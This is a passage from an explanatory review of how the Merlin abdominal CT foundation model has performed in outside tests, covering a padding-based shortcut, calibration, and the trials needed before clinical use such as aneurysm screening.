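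The scans also cover a narrow range of practice. The latest are from 2018, so researchers can't use them to test a model on equipment or protocols that hospitals adopted later. Nearly all come from the portal venous phase. Chen and colleagues found that F1 and sensitivity were 15% to 30% lower on arterial and non-contrast scans, so a model could do well on Merlin's test set and still fail on those.

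Some findings have too few cases for comparing models. In *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* (2026), the Merlin test included scans from only 17 patients with an abdominal aortic aneurysm and 79 without. Six models had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87 on that finding. A standard formula gives each score a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the order of the models could be mostly due to chance.

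Repeated use of the same test set can also inflate published scores, because teams tend to publish the version that scored best on it. If a team tried 20 equally good versions, each with an independent chance error as large as Durugöl and colleagues' confidence interval implies, the best version's score would be about 0.006 too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller because versions tested on the same scans share much of their error, but the gap between FlexiCT-3D-VLM and GreenRFM is only 0.002.

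Some teams also change the split. According to Myronenko and colleagues, a report-writing model called Resolution Meets Reduction was trained on 19,361 Merlin scans. The released training set has only 15,314, so at least 4,000 of the scans apparently came from the validation or test sets. The model's results on Merlin aren't comparable with those of teams that used the official split.

Researchers can use the same data more rigorously. *GreenRFM* used Merlin's scans for training, but also used 14,038 abdominal scans from a hospital in Anhui, China, for outside testing. Durugöl and colleagues had to treat every scan as a separate patient, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The patient identifiers in *Merlin Plus* should help teams avoid this problem.

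### How widely researchers use it

At least 20 papers and preprints besides Stanford's own have used the scans for training, testing or annotation, most of them in 2026, and the true number is probably higher. That is quick uptake for a medical dataset that requires a signed agreement.

Citation counts are a poor substitute for checking the papers individually, because researchers cite Merlin for its weights, its data, or only as background. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, for example, tested the released weights and didn't need the dataset. Hugging Face download counts cover only the model, not the scans. The number of people who have accepted Stanford's data-use agreement would be a better measure of use, though some of them will never have opened the files.

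There are also fewer independent groups than papers, because some papers share authors. Zongwei Zhou of Johns Hopkins is an author of *Merlin Plus*, *Report Supervision*, *BenchX* and the NV-Reason-CT paper, and Akshay Chaudhari, who led the Merlin project, is an author of *Merlin Plus* and *BenchX*. The Wisconsin, NVIDIA and Anhui work shows that use has spread well beyond Stanford and Johns Hopkins, but it is all research, and none of it shows that a hospital has used a model trained on these scans to care for patients.

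## How has the model performed in other researchers' hands?

Several groups outside Stanford have tested Merlin on scans from other hospitals. Without further training, Merlin usually did only moderately better than guessing, and on one liver test it did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Training it on local scans, or training a small classifier on its embeddings, often helped a lot. Comparisons with newer models are mixed. RADAR, trained on far more scans, was clearly better at telling liver tumours apart, but Pillar-0 only matched Merlin in a test at two Egyptian hospitals.

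### Checking for findings at another hospital

The largest outside test used 14,290 abdominal scans from University of Pennsylvania patients. In *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations*, researchers at Penn and in Germany tested Merlin zero-shot on 30 findings, taking the correct answers from the radiologists' reports. Merlin's mean AUROC was 0.656.

The group was mainly testing its own model, ACT, which averaged 0.683 and did best on 18 of the 30 findings. Merlin came second of six models overall, and it beat ACT on enlarged spleens, enlarged livers and fatty livers. It did much worse on some emergencies. ACT's AUROC for bowel obstruction was 0.85, 0.27 above the next-best model, so Merlin scored at most 0.58. For free air, ACT scored 0.77 and Merlin at most 0.65. Free air was also one of Merlin's weak points in Stanford's own external testing.

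ACT learned about the abdomen from Stanford's released scans and reports, though it also trained on chest scans from elsewhere. Stanford's data therefore probably contain enough information to recognise a bowel obstruction at another hospital, and Merlin's design or training did not capture it.

It is less clear how much the change of hospital lowered Merlin's performance. In *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, researchers at Harvard and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute ran the same weights zero-shot on Stanford's test scans and got a mean AUROC of 0.773, which is 0.12 higher than at Penn. But other teams' scores for Merlin on Stanford's scans range from about 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the labels and the wording of the phrases, so differences in method could account for the whole gap.

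### Telling liver tumours apart

Radiologists also have to identify the type of tumour. A haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels in the liver, usually needs no further tests. If a model misclassifies a cancer as a haemangioma, treatment may be delayed.

University of Tokyo researchers tested Merlin on this task in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*. They used public scans of 517 patients from a hospital in Beijing. Of these, 103 had hepatocellular carcinoma (the main type of primary liver cancer), 100 had cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, 218 had metastases from breast or bowel cancer, and 96 had haemangiomas. Each patient had scans from four contrast phases.

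The researchers first used Merlin's existing outputs. They compared its probabilities for three phenotype codes, one for each type of cancer, and took the code with the highest probability as its answer. They left out patients with liver haemangiomas because no code covers that condition specifically. Merlin was right for 45.6% of the remaining 421 patients, while always answering "metastasis" would have been right for 52%.

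The test was somewhat unfair to Merlin because the codes were only rough substitutes for the diagnoses. The code used for bile duct cancer covers all cancers of the liver and its bile ducts, including hepatocellular carcinoma. In Merlin's training data, a patient with a specific code also had the broader code above it. A model that had learned this perfectly would never give hepatocellular carcinoma the higher probability of the two, so it would get all 103 of those patients wrong. The Tokyo researchers also did not try text phrases, the usual way to query Merlin about a finding. The 45.6% result is good evidence against using these codes to choose between diagnoses, but weak evidence about how much Merlin's image encoder can distinguish.

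A linear probe is a better test of the encoder. The researchers trained one on Merlin's embeddings of all four phases, and it classified 60.9% of the 517 patients correctly, with haemangiomas now included. Always answering "metastasis" would have given 42%. A probe trained the same way on RADAR's embeddings classified 79.9% correctly. Merlin's probe misclassified 39 of the 421 cancers as haemangiomas, compared with five for RADAR's.

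In an earlier study, RADAR outperformed most of 26 radiologists at detecting findings. Its developers trained it on 424,911 abdominal examinations, about 28 times as many as Merlin was trained on. Those scans covered three contrast phases, whereas Merlin's were nearly all portal venous. RADAR also produces a separate embedding for the liver, while Merlin produces only one for the whole abdomen. The Tokyo researchers could not separate the effects of these differences, but the contrast phases seem to matter. In a five-way version of the task, adding the other three phases to the portal venous one raised RADAR's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and Merlin's by only 2.5.

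Merlin did much worse when the researchers tested the classifier on scans from another hospital. They trained new probes on the Beijing patients' arterial-phase scans and applied them unchanged to 82 arterial-phase scans from a hospital in Jiangsu, China. Merlin's probe was 32.9% accurate across three types of tumour, lower than the 43% from always answering "haemangioma". It classified 34 of the 35 haemangiomas as cancer. RADAR's probe was 65.9% accurate.

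The researchers then recalibrated the probes by training a small model on some of the Jiangsu scans to adjust the output probabilities. This raised Merlin's accuracy to 57.3%, but it now called 22 of the 47 cancers haemangiomas, compared with four before. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this increase in the most dangerous kind of error. RADAR's accuracy rose to 76.8%, but it missed six cancers, up from none.

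The Beijing classifiers may also have relied partly on clues unrelated to the tumours. All the patients with breast cancer metastases were women. Of those with hepatocellular carcinoma, 80% were men and two thirds had cirrhosis, which changes the whole liver. The Tokyo researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such shortcuts. These shortcuts could help explain why Merlin's classifier transferred so badly.

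### Recovering what the average discards

One explanation the Tokyo researchers offer is that a single embedding for the whole abdomen dilutes the information about a small tumour. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* tests this idea more directly. It leaves Merlin's weights unchanged but uses the encoder's output before the final averaging, when it is still a grid of 490 cells.

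They used TotalSegmentator, a public outlining tool, to find 44 organs and other structures in each scan. For each structure, they averaged only the cells that overlap it to get one embedding. A small network then combined information across structures, since judging whether a spleen is enlarged may depend on the size of the organs around it. They trained this network to match each structure with the relevant text in the radiologist's report, and the whole scan with the full report. Training took less than an hour once they had saved Merlin's outputs.

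The mean AUROC for Stanford's 30 findings rose from 0.773 to 0.821, and to 0.837 when the researchers gave more weight to the organs relevant to each finding. The largest gains were on subtle findings in a single organ, such as kidney cysts and calcium on the aortic valve. Detection of free air and blood clots, which can occur in many places, improved less. A simpler version that handled each structure separately scored 0.798, so roughly half of the gain to 0.821 came from separating the organs and the rest from the other changes.

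Fine-tuning Merlin's encoder along with the new network added only 0.008, so most of the benefit came from using the existing encoder's output more carefully. That is good news for hospitals without much computing power. However, the researchers trained the new network on Stanford reports and tested it on Stanford patients. Nobody has yet measured how much it would help with abdominal scans from another hospital.

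### Adapting Merlin in Taiwan

Kartika and colleagues tested whether a hospital can adapt Merlin using only its own scans and reports. They collected 3,599 portal venous scans from 2,144 patients at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital, of which 1,713 scans showed hepatocellular carcinoma. Many of the other patients had fatty livers, hepatitis or cysts, which makes the comparison more realistic than one against only healthy patients.

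Merlin's zero-shot AUROC on 676 test scans was 0.65. Its accuracy was 57%, about the same as answering "no cancer" every time, and its F1 score of 0.61 was about the same as flagging every scan.

The group then continued Merlin's original training on 2,124 local scans and their reports. The table shows the results, including those for BiomedCLIP, the general two-dimensional model that Stanford also used for comparison.

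| Model | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin without fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned on the same scans and reports | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Merlin with about 1% of the parameters trained | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Merlin with all parameters trained | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Nobody had to label scans to train Merlin, although the reports would often have mentioned the cancer. Its CT pretraining seems to have helped, since it scored well above BiomedCLIP. Merlin is still far from the best available approach. A review that Kartika and colleagues cite found an average AUROC of 0.95 for models trained specifically on labelled liver cancers, though the patients were different.

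The fine-tuned scores are probably slightly optimistic. The group tried four starting values for the temperature in the training loss and reported results for all four on the same test scans. The table shows the scores for the best value, 1.0. A common default, 0.07, gave AUROCs of only 0.75 and 0.77.

### The slice-count shortcut

Kartika and colleagues had originally published higher scores. They lowered them after discovering that scans with and without liver cancer tended to have different numbers of slices, and that Merlin's standard preprocessing made this difference visible to the model. The shortcut works as follows:

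1. Merlin's software pads short scans to 160 slices, 3 mm apart, so the number of blank slices reveals a scan's length. For example, a 240 mm scan leaves 80 blank slices, while a 420 mm scan leaves only 20.
2. Suppose the hospital usually takes shorter scans of patients with known liver cancer, perhaps because their doctors ask only about the liver. A scan with many blank slices is then more likely to show cancer.
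3. Fine-tuning rewards the model for matching scans with their reports. Blank slices are much easier to detect than a tumour, so the model can learn to match heavily padded scans with reports that mention cancer.
4. The test patients come from the same hospital and follow the same pattern. The model gets a good test score without having learned much about livers, and the score may collapse at a hospital with different scanning habits.

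To fix this, the group cropped each scan, keeping the whole liver, then stretched or compressed it to 160 slices instead of adding blank ones. This removes the most obvious clue, but another may remain. If scans still differ in length after cropping, stretching them by different amounts changes how tall the organs look, and a model could learn to use that instead.

Kartika and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a scan influenced the model most, but the maps did not reveal the problem. The fine-tuned model's heat maps highlighted the liver both before and after the correction, so a sensible-looking heat map is poor evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut.

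Other checks are more informative. Without using any AI, a hospital can rank its test patients by number of slices alone and calculate the AUROC. If it is well above or below 0.5, the shortcut is available. To find out whether the model uses it, the hospital can replace all the anatomy in each scan with a uniform grey, leave the blank slices in place, and run the model again. The model should then do no better than guessing. The hospital can also add blank slices to a scan, without pushing any anatomy out of the frame, and see whether the prediction changes. Finally, it can compare only patients whose scans have similar lengths.

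These checks make sense for anyone who trains a classifier on Merlin with its standard preprocessing, as the Tokyo researchers did. They matter most when patients with and without a disease came from different clinics or had scans for different reasons.

Fine-tuning may also damage abilities that a model already has. To test for this, Kartika and colleagues ran the adapted models on VerSe, the public spine scans that Stanford had used to test for fractures. The original Merlin had an F1 score of 0.76. Training 1% of the parameters lowered the score to 0.65, and training all of them lowered it to 0.31.

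This test provides less evidence for training fewer parameters than the scores suggest. About 65% of the VerSe scans had a fracture, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.79, higher than the original model. The fully fine-tuned model detected only 19% of the fractures, but 83% of the scans it flagged did have one. It may have become less likely to answer "fracture" without losing much of its ability to distinguish scans with fractures from those without. An AUROC would have helped to show whether that ability had fallen substantially. Either way, a hospital that fine-tunes Merlin for one disease should retest it before using it for anything else.

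### Scans without contrast in Egypt

Contrast dye is expensive and unsuitable for some patients, including many with kidney disease. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Elbakry, Sheha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models perform on scans taken without it. Almost none of Merlin's training scans were of this kind.

The group collected scans of 1,254 patients from two Egyptian hospitals. It fine-tuned Merlin, Pillar-0 and M3D, a general model for three-dimensional medical images, on 760 patients from the first hospital. It then tested them on 219 other patients there and 169 at the second hospital. The task covered 53 diseases. A language model extracted the correct answers from reports that radiologists had written while viewing the contrast scans.

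| Mean AUROC | First hospital, no contrast | First hospital, several phases | Second hospital, no contrast | Second hospital, several phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.691 | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.686 |
| Pillar-0 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| M3D | 0.662 | 0.697 | 0.593 | 0.624 |

Merlin came first in every column, but its lead over Pillar-0 on non-contrast scans is too small to be meaningful. With 53 diseases and a few hundred patients, many diseases must have had only a handful of cases. On non-contrast scans, Merlin did better on the liver at both hospitals, and Pillar-0 did better on the pancreas and kidneys.

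Elbakry and colleagues conclude that Merlin keeps over 90% of its diagnostic power without contrast. They divide its score without contrast (0.691) by its score with contrast (0.765), but guessing already scores 0.5. Measured above that baseline, Merlin keeps 0.191 of 0.265, or about 72%, so contrast matters more than their summary suggests.

Merlin's report writer did very badly before fine-tuning, scoring 6.3 out of 100 at the first hospital on GREEN, a measure that uses a language model to check a draft for clinical errors. After fine-tuning, it scored 35.0 there and 26.6 at the second hospital. CT2Rep, a report-writing model originally designed for chest scans, scored 65.0 and 40.5 after the same local training.

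These scores need careful interpretation because the models had to reproduce reports based on images they never received. In the group's example, a draft written from a non-contrast scan describes the portal vein as free of clots, which doctors normally need contrast to judge. The draft was correct, but the model may just have learned that most reports say this.

### Why the chest results disagree

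Blankemeier and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Merlin's embeddings matched a dedicated chest model, even though Merlin was trained on abdominal scans. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) found that Merlin was close to useless for lung cancer screening.

Hoq and colleagues used chest scans of 765 people, 182 of whom had lung cancer, from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. They trained a small classifier on Merlin's embeddings and tested it on 153 people. The AUROC was 0.507, which is about chance. It rose to 0.567 after a program removed the slices that didn't show the lungs. Sybil, a model built to predict lung cancer, scored 0.886 on the original scans, but its developers trained it on data from the same trial, possibly including some of these patients.

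Only 36 of the people in the test had cancer, so Merlin's scores have a margin of error of about ±0.11. Even the top of that range would be a poor result for a screening tool.

The researchers blame the mismatch between abdominal training and chest scans. But they also gave Merlin one slice at a time and averaged the scores, even though its encoder is designed for a block of 160 slices. Most slices from a person with lung cancer don't show the tumour, so averaging would dilute any signal the classifier found.

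A third study helps separate these explanations. In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) compared their own model, VoxelFM, with Merlin and three others. They kept every model's weights fixed and trained small classifiers on the outputs, using three-dimensional scans.

| Study | Task | Input | Labelled training data | Merlin's result |
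|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blankemeier and colleagues | 24 conditions, some of them also visible in the abdomen | Whole scans | 57,468 scans | Level with CT-FM, a chest model |
| Moreno-Aguado and colleagues | 18 chest findings | Three-dimensional scans | A large public chest collection | AUROC 0.798 |
| Moreno-Aguado and colleagues | Blood clots in the lungs | Three-dimensional scans | About 5,100 scans | AUROC 0.597 |
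| Hoq and colleagues | Lung cancer | Single slices | 459 people | AUROC 0.507 to 0.567 |

Merlin can be useful for chest scans, since it scored 0.798 on the 18 findings. Single-slice input can't fully explain its failures, because it also did badly on blood clots with three-dimensional input and thousands of training scans. Those clots were detectable, since VoxelFM scored 0.760 on them.

Target size seems to matter a great deal. Many of the conditions in Stanford's test, such as fluid around the lungs, take up a lot of space, whereas clots and early lung cancers can be tiny. When Moreno-Aguado and colleagues trained a small network to locate lung nodules, it missed their centres by an average of 19.7 mm when it used Merlin's output and 8.4 mm when it used VoxelFM's.

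Small, faint targets are a problem for other models too. In *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested ten CT models, including Merlin, on three collections of chest scans. Among similar findings in the same organ, those that stood out more from the surrounding tissue had AUROCs 0.18 higher on average, and larger ones had AUROCs 0.16 higher. Even the models trained on chest scans performed close to chance on some faint lung nodules. The researchers attribute this weakness to compressing a whole scan into one embedding, an explanation that is consistent with the results of separating Merlin's output by organ.

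The amount of training data probably also mattered. In Moreno-Aguado and colleagues' test for COVID-19, Merlin's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.54 when they cut the training set to 184 scans. Hoq and colleagues had 459 people for a harder task. Their result is a good reason not to use Merlin for lung cancer screening in this way, but repeating the test with whole scans would show how much of the failure came from using single slices.

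### How it compares with newer models

The table includes only tests in which Merlin and a newer model processed the same scans.

| Test | Merlin | Newer model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour type, Beijing | 60.9% correct | RADAR, 79.9% | University of Tokyo |
| Liver tumour type, Jiangsu, after recalibration | 57.3% correct | RADAR, 76.8% | University of Tokyo |
| 53 diseases, second Egyptian hospital, several phases | AUROC 0.686 | Pillar-0, 0.667 | Elbakry and colleagues |
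| 30 abdominal findings, Penn | AUROC 0.656 | ACT, 0.683 | ACT's developers |
| 30 abdominal findings, Stanford | AUROC 0.810 | VoxelFM, 0.797 | VoxelFM's developers |
| 18 chest findings | AUROC 0.798 | VoxelFM, 0.870 | VoxelFM's developers |

RADAR's lead is the most convincing because it is large and was measured by researchers who built neither model. The comparison covers only liver tumours, though, and the Tokyo researchers say their results don't show which model is better overall.

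Merlin's small lead over VoxelFM at Stanford could be due to chance. Merlin also had an advantage there because it had trained on that hospital's reports, which were the source of the labels for the 30 findings.

*Pillar-0* (2025) reports a much larger lead over Merlin than the Egyptian test would suggest. Its developers trained the Pillar-0 model on 42,990 abdominal scans, 86,411 chest scans and a smaller number of head CT and breast MRI scans. On scans from the hospital that supplied this training data, it beat Merlin and three other models by 7.8 to 15.8 AUROC points, but that test favored Pillar-0 because the scanners and patients were similar to those in its training data. The paper also reports that Pillar-0 beat the same models on scans from Stanford, which is more impressive because Merlin had the advantage there.

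These comparisons are not fully independent, because Adam Yala and three other researchers co-wrote both the Pillar-0 and Merlin papers. Chevli and colleagues independently tested ten models on chest scans, and Pillar-0 ranked in the top three when they classified each scan by its most similar neighbours. Merlin was the only one of the ten trained without chest scans, so Pillar-0 was likely to beat it clearly. For abdominal scans, the best independent evidence is still the near tie in Egypt.

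Merlin's frozen output is a poor starting point for outlining organs. Across 117 structures, Moreno-Aguado and colleagues measured a Dice score of 0.751 with Merlin, compared with 0.889 for VoxelFM and 0.883 for the older M3D. Stanford's near tie with nnU-Net is consistent with this result, because Stanford trained a decoder that also uses the detailed output of Merlin's earlier layers. A hospital that wants organ outlines should use Stanford's separate segmentation software instead of relying on the embeddings alone.

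Some researchers still choose Merlin over the alternatives. *Glyph* (2026) describes a tool that searches for links between patients' scans, reports and laboratory tests. Its outside test groups included Mayo Clinic patients. For each type of data, the developers chose the model they considered the best performing at the time, which for CT was Merlin. They used Merlin's embeddings without changing its weights.

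*Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* describes Percival, a model trained on more than 400,000 pairs of CT scans and reports from the Penn Medicine BioBank, over 25 times as many scans as Merlin. The larger training set alone doesn't show that Percival is better, and the two models apparently haven't been compared on the same test yet. A fair comparison would need patients from a third hospital, because Percival was trained on Penn's scans and Merlin on Stanford's.

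## What evidence would be needed before it could be used on patients?

Merlin would need a separate clinical test for each job a hospital wanted it to do. Its results on the 752 tasks that Blankemeier and colleagues tested are good evidence that it has learned a lot about abdominal scans, but an average over so many tasks can hide a failure on the one a hospital cares about. The group also used only old scans, so Merlin's answers didn't affect any patient's care.

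Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A model's performance depends on the patients and the setting, and it may get worse when either changes, so even a model for a simple task needs a lot of testing.

### A simple job: finding aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the aorta, the body's largest artery, where it passes through the abdomen. Doctors usually diagnose one when the artery is at least 3 cm wide. Most aneurysms cause no symptoms, but a large one can burst, which is often fatal. Surgeons can repair large aneurysms before they burst, and doctors monitor small ones with repeat scans.

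Abdominal CT scans normally show the aorta whatever the reason for the scan, so software could check them for aneurysms without extra scanning. Merlin could plausibly do this. Blankemeier and colleagues name aneurysms among the findings on which it still did well at an outside hospital, though they give no separate figure for them in the text.

The developers would start by writing down the intended use, for example:

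> The software checks portal venous CT scans of the abdomen in adults aged 50 or over who have no known or suspected aneurysm. It alerts the reporting radiologist to a possible aneurysm of 3 cm or more. The radiologist measures the aorta before signing the report. The absence of an alert does not rule out an aneurysm.

This wording excludes scans without contrast, which were almost absent from Merlin's training data. It also excludes patients whose doctors already know about the aneurysm, because an alert would give those doctors no new information.

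The statement also makes it possible to estimate what the tool could add. Suppose 2% of patients have an aneurysm and radiologists fail to report one in ten of these. In 10,000 scans, they would miss 20 of 200 aneurysms. A tool that catches 90% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 5% of other scans would find 18 of those 20 and raise 490 false alarms. That is about 27 false alarms for each additional aneurysm, which may be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss each one in a few seconds. The tool may well find fewer than 18, since the aneurysms that radiologists miss are probably smaller than average.

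Next, the developers would freeze Merlin's weights, package version, preprocessing, alarm threshold, and the phrases that describe an aneurysm and its absence. The threshold could be the margin by which the "present" phrases must match the scan better than the "absent" ones, and developers would choose it using patients who are not in the final test. If they changed a phrase after seeing the test results, they would need new test patients.

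A study in Guangzhou, China, followed this order with another CT model. According to the registry entry republished in Tundra Space's *Prospective User Study and Multicenter Validation of Multimodal Medical Imaging Large Models*, the researchers locked their model before testing it on newly collected scans from two centres. They enrolled 310 people and finished in July 2026.

### Measuring the aorta instead of searching the report

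Stanford took its correct answers from old reports. A clinical test needs a better reference standard, the method used to decide who has the disease. Two radiologists could measure the aorta on every scan without seeing Merlin's output or each other's measurements, and a third could settle disagreements.

They would also need a rule for borderline cases, because a 1 mm difference in measurement can move an aorta from 2.9 cm to 3.0 cm, where it counts as an aneurysm. *Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter* is a useful example to follow. In this prospective study, 79 patients had scans with and without contrast. The researchers compared AI-assisted measurements on the non-contrast scans with manual measurements on the contrast scans, and decided beforehand that the upper confidence limit for the average difference had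 to be below 1.5 mm. The average difference was 1.10 mm, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.18.

Checking only the scans that Merlin flags, plus a sample of the rest, works badly for rare conditions. In 6,950 scans with 139 aneurysms, the tool in the example above would flag about 466 scans and miss 14 aneurysms among the other 6,484. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged scans would contain only about two of those 14 aneurysms, too few to estimate how many the tool misses.

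### How many patients?

The test should include every eligible patient at several hospitals over a set period (a consecutive series), with one scan each. This prevents researchers from choosing easy cases and keeps the disease as rare in the test as it is in practice.

Existing studies of aneurysm software fall well short of this. *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI for Opportunistic Screening of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* (Kodenko, Vasilev and colleagues, 2022) reviewed tools for non-contrast scans. According to a later review, *The Expansion of Artificial Intelligence in Modifying and Enhancing the Current Management of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, it included eight studies with a total of 355 cases, 77% of which had an aneurysm. Mean sensitivity was 95% and mean specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the tool correctly does not flag) was 96.6%. With aneurysms that common, about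 99% of the tool's alarms would be correct, but if only 2% of patients had one, about 36% would be.

The number of aneurysms in the test determines how precisely it can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

patients with the disease. If the developers expect 90% sensitivity and want to know it to within 5 percentage points, they need 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 patients with aneurysms. If 2% of patients have one, that takes about 6,950 consecutive patients.

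Even 6,950 patients would be slightly too few, because the number of aneurysms will vary by chance, and there is roughly a 50% chance of finding fewer than 139. About 8,000 patients would give a 95% chance of reaching that target.

Stanford may already have access to enough scans for this stage. The three outside hospitals supplied 37,855 abdominal scans, which would include roughly 750 with an aneurysm if 2% showed one. Blankemeier and colleagues would have to check that the scans form a consecutive series, remove repeat scans and patients with known aneurysms, and measure the aortas.

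### Checking different patients and scanners

Merlin could have an overall sensitivity of 90% and still perform poorly for some groups of patients. The developers should decide beforehand to report results by age, sex, ethnicity, body size, scanner and contrast phase. Blankemeier and colleagues describe their patients in most of these respects but do not break down Merlin's accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity.

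The model's performance in women would be hard to check because aneurysms are much more common in men. If 28 of the 139 patients with aneurysms were women, the margin of error for women would be about 11 points. Results by ethnicity could be even less precise. Stanford's whole collection includes 952 Black patients, and if 2% had an aneurysm, that would be about 19 people. The hospital also had no recorded ethnicity for 28% of its patients. A study would have to recruit more people from these groups to measure performance precisely in each.

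Scanner settings also matter. At the out-of-state hospital, 31% of the scans used a tube voltage of 140 kilovolts, compared with less than 3% at Stanford. Blood that contains contrast dye looks less bright at higher voltages, which could affect how well Merlin distinguishes the inside of the aorta from its surroundings. Images of larger patients are also noisier because the X-rays pass through more tissue.

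If the developers wanted to include non-contrast scans, they would have to test these separately. Patients who can't have contrast dye are often older or have kidney disease, so they may be more likely than average to have an aneurysm.

### Why an alarm threshold can fail at another hospital

A model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still need a different alarm threshold at each, because good ranking doesn't guarantee good *calibration*. Collins and colleagues define calibration as agreement between a model's estimates and what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of having an aneurysm, about 100 of them will have one. Halving all its estimates would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, since the patients would stay in the same order.

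Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy patients and one centred on 3 for patients with aneurysms, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developers set the threshold at 1.645, so that 5% of healthy patients trigger an alarm. Then two other hospitals start using the model. Because of differences in their scanners, all scores are 0.5 lower at one and 0.5 higher at the other. The table shows what would happen if each hospital had 10,000 patients, 200 of them with an aneurysm.

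| Hospital | AUROC | Aneurysms caught | Aneurysms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developers set the threshold | 0.98 | 182 | 18 | 490 |
| Scores 0.5 lower | 0.98 | 161 | 39 | 157 |
| Scores 0.5 higher | 0.98 | 194 | 6 | 1,236 |

The AUROC gives no warning of the extra missed aneurysms at one hospital or the flood of false alarms at the other.

Estimated probabilities can also become wrong where the disease is rarer, even if the scores don't shift. For example, a model calibrated at a clinic where 10% of patients have an aneurysm might give a patient there a 50% chance of having one. At a hospital where 2% have one, the model would still estimate 50% for the same scan, but the actual chance would be about 16%.

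Converting Merlin's zero-shot similarities into probabilities would require data from patients whose diagnoses are known. A hospital can recalibrate those probabilities, or the ones for phenotype codes, on its own patients, but it then has to test the result on different patients. When the University of Tokyo researchers recalibrated their liver classifier, for example, its accuracy improved but it mistook more cancers for harmless growths.

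### From accurate software to useful software

Once Merlin had proved accurate, a reader study would test whether it helps radiologists. Each radiologist would read the same scans with and without the tool, several weeks apart and in random order. The researchers would count how many more aneurysms radiologists found with the tool and how many of its false alarms they accepted. They should also check whether radiologists miss other findings when they are busy with alerts, and whether they look less carefully at the aorta when there is no alert.

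The hospital would then run Merlin silently, processing new scans as they arrive without showing the results to anyone caring for the patients. This can reveal problems that don't arise with a tidy research dataset. For instance, Blankemeier and colleagues note that contrast-phase labels in hospital image files are often missing or wrong, so a live system would need another way to choose the right series.

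Running the tool silently also shows the hospital how many alarms to expect. With 50 eligible scans a day, the tool in the example would raise about three alarms, of which about one would be correct. If it raised 15, staff would know something was wrong before the tool affected any patient.

iAorta, a Chinese system, is a good example of how far such testing can go. It looks for acute aortic syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes tears in the wall of the aorta, on non-contrast scans. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionising acute aortic syndrome diagnosis*, who developed it, summarise these stages:

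| Stage | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scans from eight centres | 20,750 | Sensitivity 95.4% to 98.4%, specificity 92.9% to 94.7% |
| Reader study | Not given in the summary | Trainees' sensitivity rose from 60.3% to 91.9% |
| Existing scans from routine care | 137,525 | Sensitivity 91.3% to 94.2%, specificity 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Live use in one emergency department | 15,584 patients | Sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 99.4% |

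They also ran a prospective comparison with 13,846 patients before the live pilot. Sensitivity was lower and specificity higher on routine scans than in the research collection, so accuracy on research scans is an unreliable guide to accuracy in practice.

During the two-month pilot, iAorta sent live alerts to radiologists and helped them find 21 of 22 cases. The specificity implies about 90 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in five was correct. That seems acceptable for a condition that can kill within hours. But the pilot had only 22 cases among more than 15,000 patients, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 86.4% to 100%. At the same rate of disease, narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 52,000 patients.

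*A Deep Learning System for Rapid and Accurate Warning of Acute Aortic Syndrome on Non-contrast CT in China* (2024) describes a case in which an alert helped even though the radiologist couldn't confirm it from the same scan. The patient had abdominal pain, and doctors suspected an abdominal emergency. The paper's system, iAorta, flagged the non-contrast scan. The radiologist still saw no definite sign of an aortic tear, but the team ordered a contrast scan, which showed one. The diagnosis came 94 minutes after admission.

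The evidence that iAorta speeds up diagnosis in general is weaker. Wang and colleagues report an average of 102 minutes in the pilot and compare it with a median of 4.3 hours in an international registry. The registry figure covers only one type of tear, at other hospitals and in earlier years, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the software.

### Do patients benefit?

Finding more aneurysms does not necessarily prevent deaths, because some patients will never have a rupture and others will be too frail for surgery. An outcome study would therefore have to follow patients after the alert and count confirmed aneurysms, repeat scans, operations, complications, ruptures and deaths. Ideally, it would randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool.

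Randomising whole days may be better, because a radiologist who has just seen several alerts may look more closely at the next patient's aorta. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes a trial that did this at five NHS trusts in England, with AI prioritising chest X-rays on some days but not on others.

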